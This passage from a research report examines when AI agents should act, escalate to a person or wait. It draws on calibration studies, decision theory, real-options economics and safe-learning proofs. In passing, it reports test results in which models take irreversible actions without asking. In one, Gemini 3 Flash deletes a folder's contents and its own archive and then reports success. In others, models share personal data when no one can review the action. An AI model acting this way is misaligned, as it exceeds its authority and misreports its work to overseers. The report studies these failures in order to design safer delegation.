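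This correction stops working when the bias exceeds 25 points, because the threshold would then have to be above 100% and the agent would always ask. The three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested on programming tasks overestimated their success by 34 to 55 points on average.

A company can instead recalibrate the estimates by fitting a curve that converts stated confidence into observed success rates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this cut the average gap between confidence and success from 42 points to 1. But the model had been almost as confident on failed tasks as on successful ones, and rescaling can't separate the two. Most of the corrected estimates would presumably be near the model's true success rate of 35%, so with a threshold of 75% the model would still ask about nearly everything. Matsnev also found that agents' confidence was too high to read as a probability, though it was useful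 for ranking their actions, and suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have already chosen.

An agent's overconfidence may also grow as its environment becomes less familiar, which would justify raising the confidence it needs to act without asking. An agent that always reported 84% confidence on Singh and colleagues' terminal tasks would need no correction on the original versions. On the altered versions it would be 31 points too confident, and it should ask every time if one error is as bad as four questions.

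Training may reduce miscalibration. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a method that trains models on mathematics problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning. On science and general-knowledge questions, which the training did not cover, the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did under the strongest method that used a single confidence estimate, but some miscalibration remained.

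A company must measure a bias before it can correct it, and a new environment has no record of past results. The company can have the agent propose its first 50 deletions without carrying them out, then compare the proposals with the engineer's decisions. If the agent is right about 60% of the time, a sample of 50 measures that rate with a standard error of about 7 points, which is enough to reveal a bias of 31 points but not one of 5. The comparison also needs someone who knows the right answer. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* points out that nobody can observe a user's intent directly, even afterwards, so a threshold for how well an action matches that intent must use a noisy substitute.

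Shaikh proves a limit on the loss from bad probability estimates. If the company sets the threshold where acting and asking have the same expected loss, the extra loss per decision is at most the loss from an error multiplied by the average gap between estimated and true probability. For example, if the average gap is 15 percentage points and an error is as bad as four questions, bad estimates add the equivalent of at most 0.6 questions per decision.

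An agent's confident errors are the worst, because no threshold will catch them. In a simulation, when Shaikh gave 30% of the failing tasks the same warning signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The agent also escalated 37% of cases instead of 47%, although it needed more help.

### Costlier and irreversible errors

An unfamiliar environment can also make each mistake more expensive. The agent may not know which folders have backups, or which other programs depend on them. The basic rule handles this through the cost of an error:

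| Result of a wrong deletion | Cost, in questions | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer restores the folder with one click | 1 or less | 0%: never ask |
| The engineer restores it from a backup | 4 | 75% |
| The team has to rebuild it | 50 | 98% |
| The company loses its only customer records | 10,000 | 99.99% |

The highest thresholds are hard to use. To be 95% sure that an agent makes fewer than one error in 10,000 deletions, a company would need to see about 30,000 deletions in a row without an error. For such actions, it makes more sense to require approval every time than to rely on an estimate that nobody can check.

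Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, build the same principle into what they call a delegation envelope, the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action belongs in the envelope if four conditions hold: it is what the user requested, the agent relied on acceptable evidence, it used a permitted method, and it had the authority to act. Since the agent may be unsure about any of these, the envelope contains every action for which

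Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ *α*(severity)

where *α* is a required probability that never falls as severity rises. The agent needs all four conditions at once, which is demanding. If it is 95% sure of each and they are independent, it is only 81% sure of them all (0.95⁴). That would be enough for a folder with a backup but not for one that the team would have to rebuild.

The main example is an agent that rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. It may reserve a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by less than a set amount, and it may draft a message to the traveller. It must ask about a fare close to the limit, and it needs approval to buy the ticket or change an international trip. Many envelopes would similarly allow only the reversible part of a job, such as drafting a message but not sending it, or isolating an infected computer but not deleting its data.

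Individually safe steps can form an unsafe sequence, so Armesto and Kolb add a check on the whole sequence. For example, a company may let the same person draft some payments and approve others, but not draft and approve the same payment. Armesto and Kolb don't specify the shape of *α* and report no experiments. The basic rule gives one possible shape, 1 − *a*/*e*, where *e* rises with severity.

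Any such scheme requires someone to grade the actions, and *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* proposes grading them by reversibility. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes on this basis, starting with those that have no side effects. Moving money and filing a report with a regulator are both irreversible, and the filing also has legal effect. The last two classes are changing permissions or live systems, and creating other agents, because these actions can amplify later risks. By this measure, an agent that works entirely alone but only reads data is less risky than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for someone to approve with one click, although access to sensitive data can change that.

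Companies can't rely on agents to become more careful as the stakes rise. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which the instructions escalated from archiving one file to permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash followed them without asking, deleted the archive it had just made, and reported success.

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna et al., 2026) tested this more systematically with 20 models. It took records of agents at work, changed one feature of the situation, such as the number of people affected, and had each model choose the next action. When a safe way to carry out the request existed, leading models acted unsafely in 5–7% of cases. When none existed and the agent needed to stop, ask or suggest something else, they acted unsafely in 27–40%.

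One of the changes removed the chance for anyone to review the action before it took effect. An error then does more harm because nobody can catch it, so an agent following the basic rule would raise its threshold. But after this change, models acted unsafely in 45 of the 86 cases where they had acted safely in the original situation. In one example, models that had withheld customers' personal data shared it when the user had approved the sharing in advance and was no longer available. A panel of language models judged what was safe and agreed with human labels 79% of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain.

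A threshold on the probability of being right also assumes that the agent and the company agree on what "right" means. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) show in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that delegating every possible decision to an agent makes sense only if its values match the user's almost perfectly. Delegating particular kinds of decision can be worthwhile even with a moderate mismatch, if the agent is accurate enough or can do things the user can't. This is a reason to limit an agent's authority to specific tasks, even if it has an excellent record.

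### The value of waiting

An agent can often wait instead of acting or asking. Economists have studied this choice for investments that a firm can't undo. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, give the example of a canal through Everglades National Park. The government can postpone the canal, but it can't restore the park once it has built the canal. It should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin, and the question is how large that margin should be.

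*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) illustrates the reasoning with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory's expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building it now yields an expected profit of $300. If the firm waits a year, it can see the new price and build only if the price has risen. The factory will then be worth $1,650, for a profit of $850. A 50% chance of that profit a year from now is worth $386 today. Waiting is therefore worth $86 more than building now, even though building now is profitable on average.

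In the general model, the value of a project rises and falls at random, and the firm can invest whenever it likes. It should invest when the value reaches *V*\*, which is a multiple of the cost *I*:

*V*\* = *I* × *β*/(*β* − 1)

*β* = ½ − (*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² + √([(*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² − ½]² + 2*r*/*σ*²)

Here *r* is the interest rate and *σ* is the volatility, meaning the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in the project's value. The payout rate *δ* is the income that the firm gives up each year by not yet owning the project, as a share of its value, like the rent from a building it hasn't bought. If *r* and *δ* are both 4%, the required multiples are:

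| Volatility | Value needed, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 2.0 |
| 30% | 2.8 |
| 40% | 3.7 |

At 20% volatility, *β* is 2, so the project must be worth twice its cost. At 40%, *β* is about 1.37, and the project must be worth about 3.7 times its cost. Volatility raises the threshold because a firm that waits can still profit if the value rises but avoids the loss if it falls. This is true even if the firm doesn't dislike risk. *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal, 1997) describes the choice as one between a larger benefit and an earlier one.

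*Metis AI* (2026) applies this theory to work that companies might give to AI. It cites a 1994 book by Dixit and Pindyck for the general principle, which covers any commitment that is irreversible, has an uncertain outcome and has flexible timing. Deleting a folder often meets all three conditions. The reasoning carries over to that case, but the multiples in the table don't, because a folder has no yearly volatility or payout rate.

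Suppose an agent is 90% sure that nobody needs a certain folder, and a nightly job reads every folder still in use. If wrongly deleting the folder is as bad as asking four questions, deleting it now has an expected loss of 0.4 questions, compared with 1 for asking. But keeping it until morning uses storage equivalent to only 0.1 questions, and the job will show whether the folder is still in use. The agent should therefore wait, unless it is more than 1 − 0.1/4 = 97.5% sure that nobody needs the folder.

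It can also make sense to delay asking. In Shaikh's main simulation, a small model wrote an answer in 40 steps and could escalate to a stronger model at any point. Nothing irreversible happened until the answer was complete, and each step provided more evidence about whether it would be right. A rule that didn't account for this evidence started with a threshold of 83%, above the small model's 60% initial chance of success, so it escalated 62% of tasks after one step. The best policy kept the threshold between 2% and 8% until the end, then raised it to 75%. It escalated 40% of tasks, compared with 68% under the first rule, and its accuracy was 96.0%, compared with 93.4%. Similarly, the deletion agent could keep looking through an unfamiliar server without asking, as long as it stopped before deleting anything.

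### When waiting doesn't pay

Waiting has no value if the action is reversible. McDonald and Siegel note that if a firm could always recover its investment, it would have no reason to wait. An agent can therefore avoid waiting by moving folders to cheap storage for a month instead of deleting them.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found a similar effect with questions. When simulated users could correct an answer afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied on the corrections instead. None of the other methods they compared adapted in this way. The total number of questions and corrections also fell.

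Waiting may also lose the firm money. In Pindyck's model with 20% volatility, doubling the payout rate to 8% lowers the required multiple from 2 to 1.4. If the firm must invest now or never, the ordinary rule applies and it should invest whenever the benefits exceed the cost. McDonald and Siegel also consider an opportunity that may suddenly disappear, as when a shop sells out of an item. The more likely that is, the smaller the margin a buyer should hold out for.

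Sometimes delay does irreversible damage. An exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) compares cutting carbon emissions now with waiting for a better estimate of how strongly the climate responds to them. Waiting can be best if knowledge improves quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if learning is slow and the climate may soon pass a tipping point. The deletion agent faces the same choice when a server is about to fill up.

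Finally, waiting is pointless if it brings no new information. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which studies when companies should adopt AI, cites a warning that a decision with several stages counts as an option only if there is a real choice later and something to learn before it. An agent that waits all weekend for an engineer who has left the company learns nothing. In a volatile environment, what the agent learns may also go out of date before it acts. A company can sometimes get the information without waiting, for example by having the agent delete the folders from a test copy and checking whether anything breaks.

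### The thresholds models apply by default

If a company doesn't set a threshold, when the model asks depends on its own habits. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured those habits in eight models from four families. The models predicted people's actual decisions: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each prediction came with a hint about its likely accuracy, such as the fact that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model then chose whether to implement its prediction or escalate to a person. Most conditions used 250 cases.

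All the models escalated less often as the stated accuracy rose, but their escalation rates differed widely. The researchers fitted a line to each model's results to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The basic rule then gives the cost ratio for which that threshold would be right.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in questions, that would justify it |
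|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it was certain to be right. No model's threshold was wrong in principle, because the basic instructions didn't mention costs. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would lower its threshold by 38 percentage points without knowing it. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. These are small or older models, so the individual figures matter less than the spread between them.

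The researchers also removed the hints and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 (66%) of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on toxic comments. Applying the same correction to both would have made one of those errors worse.

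Next, they told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, and counted how often each made the choice that a 75% threshold would require.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of costs | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone didn't help Qwen3.5-9B, because its predictions improved but it also escalated less. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary models also asked fewer clarifying questions when their reasoning effort was raised, and seemed to spend the extra effort composing an answer. *Act or Escalate?* used only 50 cases per condition in its runs with more reasoning, so small differences between those runs may be due to chance.

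Training worked better than instructions. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result exceeded 1. The trained model made the right choice in 98–100% of cases with cost ratios from 2 to 50, including on the film data, which it hadn't seen in training.

Without the hint, the figure fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually a number between 75% and 85%. At very high or low cost ratios this seldom mattered, because almost any estimate leads to the same choice. At a ratio of 4, where the choice depends on the estimate, the model chose correctly only 48–68% of the time. A simple program could do the same arithmetic without any training. Shaikh recommends keeping the estimate separate from the costs, so that a company can change the costs without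 retraining anything. Neither approach provides the accuracy estimate, and in an unfamiliar environment the company may have no past results from which to calculate it.

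## What can be proved about asking for help

A company with no past results for a new environment can't safely collect them by letting the agent experiment if the agent's mistakes are irreversible. Theorists have proved that an agent that starts with no knowledge can become both safe and self-sufficient by asking for help under some strong assumptions, but that in general it can't.

### Why trial and error fails

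Learning theorists measure an agent by its regret, the difference between what it earned and what a better policy would have earned. Most guarantees are that the average regret per decision will fall towards zero as the agent gains experience. An agent can meet that standard by trying every action and keeping whatever works, because early losses hardly affect a long enough average. But later success can't make up for some early mistakes, such as erasing the only copy of the customer records.

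Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Most proofs avoid the problem by assumption. In some, the agent is reset after every attempt or can always return to where it was. In others, the agent's performance is measured only against what was still possible after its mistake. An agent in Hell then counts as performing perfectly, because every action there earns the same reward.

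*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a proof that any agent guaranteed to learn the best behaviour in every environment must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. More computing power wouldn't remove this danger, because the agent needs information that doesn't come from its own experiments. One source is a person who already knows what to do.

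### How small risks add up

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, model an agent that faces a series of *T* decisions. Each time, it sees a description of the situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. The payoff *μ* of a decision is the chance that it causes no catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, given that none has happened yet. The product of all the payoffs is the chance of getting through all *T* decisions safely, and regret is the gap between the mentor's chance and the agent's:

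regret = ∏ *μ*(mentor's action) − ∏ *μ*(agent's action)

The agent never observes its payoffs, because in practice an agent can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The goal is for total regret, not just average regret, to approach zero as *T* grows, and for the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as well.

Multiplying the payoffs makes this a demanding goal. If every decision carries the same risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

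| Risk per decision | 1,000 decisions | 10,000 decisions | 100,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 99.995% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

An agent that is safe in 99.9% of its decisions would do very well in most tests, but it would almost certainly cause a catastrophe within 10,000 decisions. To keep the total risk at 1% over that many decisions, the risk per decision has to be about one in a million. The risk may also grow during a task because, as Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out, an early irreversible action can limit which corrections are possible later.

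### When asking rarely can't work

Plaut and colleagues first prove that, for any method in which the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approaches zero as *T* grows, there are environments where the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This is true even if the agent knows in advance which situations it will face.

The proof uses a mentor whose behaviour has no pattern. Suppose the deletion agent's folders lie along a line from 0 to 1 that is cut into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss determines whether keeping or deleting is perfectly safe, and the other choice is slightly risky. The mentor knows the results of the tosses, but the agent learns nothing about the next section from an answer about this one.

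The agent makes a decision about each of 1,000,000 folders and asks 1,000 questions, which leaves at least 9,000 sections without an answer. It has to guess in those sections, so it makes about 450,000 wrong decisions. The average risk per wrong decision is only 1 in 40,000, but the chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

In the proof, risk can change only gradually along the line, so dividing the line into more, narrower sections makes each mistake less dangerous. With 1,000,000 sections, even an agent that was wrong every time would have about a 78% chance of surviving. The proof therefore uses many more sections than questions, but far fewer sections than decisions.

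### When the agent can ask less and less

The positive theorem adds the assumption that the mentor follows some rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the family can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. The VC dimension is 1 for the family of rules "delete anything unopened for more than *x* days", because no choice of *x* deletes one folder but keeps another that has gone unopened for longer. The coin-toss mentor, by contrast, could produce any combination of answers across all 10,000 sections.

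The theorem holds for families with a finite VC dimension if the situations aren't too concentrated in any narrow range. Without that restriction, an opponent could keep choosing folders close to the unknown cut-off and cause an unlimited number of mistakes. The theorem also holds without the restriction for families with a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits the number of mistakes such an opponent can force.

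Both theorems also assume what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization: what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. For any situations *s* and *s′*,

|*μ*(*s*, mentor's action in *s*) − *μ*(*s*, mentor's action in *s′*)| ≤ *L* × distance between *s* and *s′*

where *L* is a constant. Without this assumption a single mistake could be fatal however familiar the situation looked, and the agent would have to make none at all. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible even when the mentor's rule is learnable.

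The method itself is simple:

1. The agent gives a weight to each rule the mentor might be following, and uses the weights to choose an action.
2. It looks for a similar situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that same action. If the nearest one is further away than a set distance, the agent asks.
3. Otherwise it acts. It also asks about a random sample of situations, and reduces the weight of any rule that disagrees with the mentor's answers.

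The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each one can be, so the total extra risk is at most the product of these two limits. The table shows how these quantities change with *T* in the version Plaut and colleagues published in 2025, when a single feature describes each situation. The figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they show only how the quantities scale.

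| Decisions | Questions | Mistakes | Risk per mistake | Total extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 10 | 1 in 100 | 10% |
| 100 million | 1 million (1%) | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

The agent makes more mistakes over a longer series of decisions, but the risk from each mistake falls faster than the number of mistakes rises. This is because the agent uses a stricter distance check when the series is longer. The risk from each mistake doesn't fall during a single run.

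This is the clearest theoretical support for friction that rises with unfamiliarity, but it also shows that such friction isn't enough. Of the million questions in the bottom row, only about 10,000 come from the distance check. The rest are asked at random, mostly in familiar situations, and without them the agent would learn too little about the mentor's rule.

### Earning rewards as well as avoiding disaster

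An agent that deletes nothing never makes a wrong deletion, but the servers still fill up. The 2025 paper therefore considers an agent that must also earn rewards, in an environment where each action affects the next situation and some situations are inescapable. It compares the agent's total reward with the mentor's when both start in the same situation and then act separately. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent ends up in Hell, the agent's regret grows with every decision.

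Under similar assumptions, the same method also makes the agent's average reward approach the mentor's, while the share of decisions on which it asks for help still approaches zero. The proof divides the regret into the loss from reaching worse situations than the mentor would have and the loss from acting worse in the situations the agent reaches. Because the method never uses the payoffs, its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that describe where each action leads, and show that the agent rarely strays from the kinds of situation the mentor would have reached. The total regret is at most *T* + 1 times the bound on catastrophe. If that bound is 1%, the agent's average reward per decision falls short of the mentor's by at most about 1% of the maximum reward.

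Similarity is what makes this possible in a large environment. Earlier proofs assumed a finite number of situations, so that an agent could eventually ask about every one. A real agent may never encounter exactly the same situation twice, so it has to reuse answers from similar ones. But the number of questions needed to cover all the possibilities rises steeply with the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants again, the bound on the share of decisions that need a question is *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)), where *n* is the number of features:

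| Features | 1 million decisions | 1 billion decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 18% | 7% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

With 100 features, the guarantee allows the agent to ask almost every time. Their agent starts with no record of past decisions, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that giving it one could greatly reduce the number of questions.

### Pessimism about failures nobody has listed

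*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that doesn't need a measure of similarity. The agent considers many possible models of the world and weights each by how well that model has predicted events so far. A setting *β* controls its pessimism. If *β* is 95%, the agent takes the models with the most weight until their combined weight passes 95%, judges each plan by the worst result any of them predicts, and chooses the plan that scores best. It hands the decision to a mentor if every plan could earn nothing, or if the mentor seems likely to do much better.

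This protects against failures that nobody has specified. For any event that has never happened, there is a model that makes the same predictions as the true one until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. No amount of experience before the event can distinguish the two. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always takes this model into account, so it either avoids the event or leaves the decision to the mentor. In the September case, such an agent, if it had never deleted anything through a pointer, would have considered a model in which doing so was ruinous.

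The probability that the agent never causes the event before the mentor does is at least

1 − (1 − *β*)/*w*

where *w* is the weight the agent gave the disaster model at the start. If *w* is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires a *β* of 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter prove that even a very pessimistic agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, with a probability of asking that approaches zero. But they can't put a limit on how long this takes, and their agent is practical to compute only when it considers a very simple set of models.

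Ebtekar and Cohen designed a simpler successor that can have several mentors. The rewards it actually receives lie between 0 and 1, but it treats a large penalty as possible. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, trying anything new could gain it little but lose it a great deal. It lets a mentor act whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times so that it can learn from the mentors.

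If the penalty is large enough, the agent is never the first to cause a given event. The required penalty doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event. The bound on the number of times the agent hands over for safety rises in proportion to the penalty, so protecting against an event that takes ten more bits to describe could mean about 1,000 times as many handovers.

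Ebtekar and Cohen also prove how fast the agent catches up with its best mentor, but catching up can be slow. If the agent discounts future rewards by 1% per step, their schedule of random handovers has a mentor in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step, and 26% around the billionth. The agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, so it may never achieve anything its mentors can't. It might also build a successor without the same restraints.

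No computer can run this agent exactly, so any real version would have to use a learned approximation. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows that such an approximation can have a low average error in training and still make large errors in rare situations. A situation that is 100 times rarer has an error bound 100 times weaker, and a situation that never occurred in training has no bound.

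An approximate agent can make every handover that the ideal agent would make if it adds a safety margin to the value at which it hands over. The margin grows with the square root of the rarity, so it may have to be ten times wider in a situation 100 times rarer. This is a mathematical version of the argument for raising the threshold where an agent's confidence may be inflated. But the margin doesn't make the two agents equally safe, because when two actions look equally good and neither agent hands over, a tiny prediction error can lead the approximate agent to choose a different action from the ideal agent.

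### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) consider an agent with no mentor. The agent has a policy that works in familiar situations, and at each step it either follows the policy or abstains. If it abstains, it gets no reward and learns nothing. If it follows the policy, it can gain at most 1 but lose any amount. The reward changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between situations.

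The agent never acts outside a trusted region around the situations it knows. It divides the region into small cells and follows its policy in each until the results show, with high confidence, that acting there does harm. It makes some harmful mistakes, but the limit on how fast rewards can change keeps them from being catastrophic.

The radius of the region is the natural logarithm of *T*, the number of decisions. It is 13.8 for a million decisions and 20.7 for a billion, so a thousandfold increase in decisions makes the radius only 50% larger. The average regret approaches zero if the situations are drawn independently from the same distribution.

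The agent needs caution because, if very distant situations are common enough, an agent that always acts the first time, however unfamiliar the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. Many standard algorithms do this, since they begin by trying every action once.

But if every situation is very unfamiliar, no method works. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 situations, all at a distance of 1,000, and *L* is 1. Abstaining every time gives up 1,000 points if the policy is good there, but acting even once loses 999 if the policy is bad. The agent can't find out whether the policy is good without risking that loss. The deletion agent would face this problem on a completely unfamiliar server with nobody to ask, where it could be sure of avoiding harm only by never acting, which would make it useless.

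Doing nothing is always safe in the model, but it might cause harm on a server that is about to fill up.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The agent is guaranteed only to do about as well as its mentor. If the mentor is an engineer with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with each decision, the engineer would probably cause one within 10,000 decisions, and an agent that meets the guarantee may too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no reliably safe mentor exists, it may be better not to use an agent for that work.

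In these models, the mentor also chooses the action, whereas an engineer at an approval gate has to judge an action that the agent has chosen. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor who would never cause a disaster may still fail to recognise the steps that lead to one. A company that wanted to stay closer to the theorems would have the agent ask "What would you do with this folder?" before showing its own plan.

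The mentor must also answer at once, whereas real reviewers may be busy or asleep. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions. Its agent learns which experts' answers are worth requesting and how to correct them, and the available experts can change over time. But the best correction for each expert must follow one fixed rule, and the guarantee concerns the total error the agent makes while learning, which is a sensible measure only if the agent can recover from its errors.

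*Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which an expert tried to cross a simulated frozen lake full of holes but never reached the other side, because it ignored how slippery the ice was. An agent that learned from the expert's route but could depart from it succeeded in 98.5% of attempts, compared with at most 28% for three other ways of using the expert. But falling into a hole only ended the attempt, so the agent could learn by falling in.

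**Similarity.** The agent must be able to measure exactly how much a situation differs from those it has asked about. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has, and say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The measure must also reflect the differences that matter. If the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm, then spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm aren't similar. In the September case, a measure based on names and sizes might have rated the pointers as almost identical to ordinary folders, and the agent would have deleted them without asking.

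Plaut and colleagues allow the situations to vary almost arbitrarily, but they assume that the mentor's rule stays the same and that the mentor's old answers remain safe in similar situations. Suppose an engineer approves an agent's request to delete a folder, and just afterward a colleague starts a job that reads it. If the agent's description of the folder doesn't include running jobs, the distance between the situations before and after the job started is zero, so the agent has no reason to ask again.

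Liaw and Plaut leave drifting inputs to future work. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee covers environments that change over time if the true pattern of change is among the models the agent considers. But the more patterns the agent considers, the harder it is to compute what it should do.

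## Agents that hand over decisions when unsure

The agents in those proofs need a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. Working systems instead score the agent's uncertainty, use past cases to set a threshold, and pass the decision to a person or a stronger model when the score crosses it.

### A robot that asks which bowl

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, describe a method called KnowNo for robots that plan with a language model. In their main example, a user tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. KnowNo works in four steps:

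1. The language model writes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probabilities it gives to the letters A to E are its confidence scores.
3. The program keeps every option whose score reaches a cut-off.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

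The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique for building sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose the robot's owner wants that rate to be 90% and has 19 past cases in which the right action is known. For each case, the program records the model's confidence in the right action. The four lowest values are 8%, 22%, 31% and 35%, and the cut-off is the second-lowest, 22%.

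This is because, if a new case comes from the same source as the 19, its right action is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking by confidence. The set leaves that action out only if it takes one of the bottom two places, which has a 2/20, or 10%, chance of happening. In general, with *N* past cases and an allowed failure rate *ε*, the program ranks the values of 1 − confidence from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up. Here that is position 20 × 0.9 = 18, which corresponds to the second-lowest confidence.

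With made-up scores, the cut-off of 22% works like this:

| Option | "Put the bowl in the microwave" | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl | 48% | 86% |
| Metal bowl | 40% | 6% |
| The other three options together | 12% | 8% |
| Options that reach 22% | Two, so the robot asks | One, so the robot acts |

KnowNo's guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, but the robot then asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues tested it with GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E whatever the question. The plan was still right in 87% of cases, against a target of 85%, but the robot needed help 86% of the time, compared with 67% with a better model.

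Even with the better model, the robot often asked for help. In the kitchen, the model chose the right plan 62% of the time without help and 87% with KnowNo. A simpler rule, which added up the model's confidence scores until they reached a set total, also reached 87% but asked for help in 81% of cases. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the lowest confidence the model gave to any right action in each past task, so the guarantee covers the whole task. A robot arm sorting food with a target of 75% planned correctly in 76% of tasks. It asked for help on 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of tasks.

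The past cases are only a sample, so the program has to aim above its target. With 400 cases, it must aim for about 89% to have a 99% chance of achieving at least 85%. Ren and colleagues took about four hours to label 400 cases for tasks with several steps. The guarantee also holds only if the person answers correctly and the robot can physically carry out the plan. The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks, although 87% of its plans were right.

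### When new cases don't resemble the old ones

The argument about the 20 places assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the others. Suppose the robot moves to a laboratory full of containers it has never seen, and the model gives the right action less than 22% confidence in four cases out of ten. The set then leaves out the right action 40% of the time instead of 10%, and the method does not detect this. If the model is confidently wrong, the set contains one wrong action and the robot carries it out without asking. The scores for the five options always add up to 100%, so at least one option looks fairly plausible even in a very strange situation.

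*Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, 2024) describes a system that reviews applications for bank accounts and gives each a set of possible labels, which can contain "fraudulent", "legitimate", both or neither. The system estimates how common similar applications were among past fraudulent ones and among past legitimate ones. A label stays in the set only if its estimate reaches a cut-off based on past cases. An application that keeps both labels is ambiguous, and one that keeps neither is unlike anything the system has learned from.

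For a familiar application, the system then estimates how likely the model and each human expert are to be right, and assigns the case to whichever of them is likely to do best and has time for it. Researchers call this learning to defer. The estimates are unreliable for unfamiliar applications, so the system ignores them and sends those applications to a person, preferring the expert with the best average record.

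Pearson tested this on applications that a first program had flagged as suspicious. A fifth of the test cases had scrambled details, and five simulated experts could together handle 40% of the cases. The table gives weighted errors per 100 applications, where a missed fraud counts as 1 and wrongly rejecting an honest customer counts as 0.056.

| Rule | Only categories scrambled, such as type of employment | All details heavily scrambled |
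|---|---|---|
| Assign cases at random | 5.31 | 6.08 |
| Always use the estimates | 5.07 | 5.89 |
| Send unfamiliar cases to people and the rest to the model | 5.23 | 5.75 |
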